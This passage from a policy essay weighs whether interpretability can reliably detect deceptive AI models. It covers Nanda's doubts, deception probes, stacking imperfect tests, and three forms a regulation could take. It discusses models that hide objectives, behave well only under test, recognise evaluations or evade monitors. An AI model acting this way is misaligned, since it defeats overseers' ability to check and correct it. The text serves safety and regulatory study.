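Nanda helped popularise interpretability and used to believe it was a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards, but he no longer does. He accepts that a deceptive model could behave perfectly in tests, but says people who make this point often assume that interpretability has no flaws as serious. Researchers can find evidence of deception in a network, but they would struggle to prove that it contains none, because they could have missed it. The podcast host Robert Wiblin summarises Nanda's view as a warning that the field's most ambitious vision is probably dead.

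One reader of *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* argued that people who understood 99.9% of a model could run only that part and discard the rest, along with any deception hidden in it. This would work if anyone understood that much of a model, but another commenter replied that no explanation so far had accounted for more than 20–50% of even the tiny parts it addressed. Nanda added that a sparse autoencoder's copy of the activations may carry information that its labels do not capture. In the formula above, the values of *f* could contain such information, and the gap between *a* and *â* could contain more.

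Other readers put more hope in probes. One cited a detector of strategic deception from the evaluation group Apollo that was 95–99% accurate. Nanda replied that he would be shocked if probes could give more than 99% confidence on new generations of models and in unfamiliar situations. He thought it more plausible for a well-studied model in a well-studied domain. Regulators mostly face the harder task, since they need to judge models that are new.

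Another reply to Nanda is that developers put a lot of effort into making a chatbot sound friendly, so what it writes about itself may be less accurate than evidence from its internals. Nanda agreed in principle. This is a good reason to use internal evidence as well as the chatbot's answers, but it does not make that evidence complete.

Nanda recommends combining several imperfect methods that make different mistakes. Suppose a behavioural test misses 20% of deceptive models and a probe misses 30%. If their mistakes are independent, only 6% of deceptive models will get past both (0.2 × 0.3). But if the probe misses every model that the test misses, 20% will still get past both, and adding the probe won't help. A regulator would need to know how much the mistakes overlap, and nobody has measured this for the most capable models.

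Both essays date from the spring of 2025. Nanda hedged his forecast, writing that he could not predict what large numbers of AI systems might discover if they did the research themselves. Still, his doubts support much the same conclusion as Amodei's caution about what the law should require now. According to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 examines AI capabilities risks and safeguards*, the review by Bengio and colleagues makes no specific policy recommendations, so it does not settle the matter either. Its findings on testing give regulators a reason to want another source of evidence, whether or not interpretability is ready to provide it.

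### Three forms a rule could take

Governments could fund the research, require companies to disclose any interpretability work they do, or forbid the release of a model until it passes an interpretability test. These options differ greatly in how much they require of the science.

| Form of rule | What the developer must do | What the rule needs from the science | Does present evidence support it? |
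|---|---|---|---|
| Fund the research | Nothing, unless the funding comes with a duty to give researchers access | Promising results | Yes |
| Require disclosure | Report its methods, findings and gaps | Methods that people can describe and others can examine | Yes |
| Require a passed test | Meet a set standard before release | Known error rates on new models, and a test that training cannot easily defeat | No |

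The Federation of American Scientists' June 2025 memo, *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership*, proposes funding interpretability research through grants, prizes and tax credits. It also proposes agreements under which companies, interpretability researchers and government agencies would look for weaknesses in systems meant for high-stakes uses and try to repair them. The AI Action Plan adopted part of these proposals. In *What's Progress and What's Not in the Trump Administration's AI Action Plan*, Stephenson, Langevin and colleagues (2025) welcomed that but warned that the plan would remain aspirational without money, staff and deadlines.

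One argument for public funding is that companies, which already pay for some of this work, have little reason to examine their competitors' models or to publish methods that make their own look bad. University researchers could do both, but only with access to activations and weights. Bau, McGrath and colleagues (2025) complain in *AI Dominance Requires Interpretability and Standards for Transparency and Security* that the American AI industry blocks the access that interpretability requires. Public money would achieve more if it came with such access, for example through a secure facility where researchers can run experiments on a model without being able to copy it.

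The Federation proposes that government purchasing favor interpretable systems and count a lack of understanding against a product. Agencies would then have to rank the products on offer, and the memo admits that such a ranking is currently difficult to define. For instance, an agency has no good way to choose the more interpretable of two large language models, and might reward the vendor that published the most attractive research.

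**Disclosure.** Amodei supports a duty to disclose safety practices, including how a company uses interpretability to test models before release. He expects companies to learn from each other and the public to see which of them behave more responsibly. For the model in the log example, a useful disclosure would state:

- whether the developer looked for internal signs that the model recognised tests, and how
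- what happened to the model's behaviour when the developer weakened them, including any result it could not explain
- how much of the activations its features failed to reproduce
- whether any training rewarded or penalised the chain of thought, or used the score of a monitor
- what access outside researchers had

A company could report only flattering results, or do no interpretability work and say so. A regulator could still learn something from that admission, particularly if competitors had found problems by looking. Selective reporting is a more serious weakness, and the remedy is to let outsiders repeat some of the work. The Federation doubts that disclosure alone would be enough to rank companies' efforts, but officials could still use the reports to decide which models to examine first.

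Disclosure could also pressure developers to produce clean results, much as a threshold would. The pressure should be weaker if release does not depend on the result and developers have to report what they trained against. Developers could send sensitive details, such as the exact design of a monitor, to the regulator in confidence so that nobody could use them to evade the monitor.

**Requiring a passed test** is the only one of the three rules that would directly stop a dangerous model, so it is the most attractive if the science can support it. A regulator would first have to know how often the test misses a hidden objective. The best way to find out is to repeat the planted-objective experiment many times, mixing faulty and sound models without telling the investigators which is which.

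One success is far too little evidence that investigators can reliably find hidden aims. By the 3/*n* rule for failure-free trials, they would have to succeed on about 60 faulty models in a row to show with 95% confidence that they miss fewer than 5% of hidden aims. They would need a similar number of sound models to show that they rarely raise false alarms.

Those figures would apply only to faults like the planted ones. An aim that arises by accident in ordinary training may leave different traces from one that researchers planted, and a more capable model may represent the same aim differently. The regulator would therefore have to repeat at least part of the trial for each new generation of models, using faults that developers had not seen and so could not train against.
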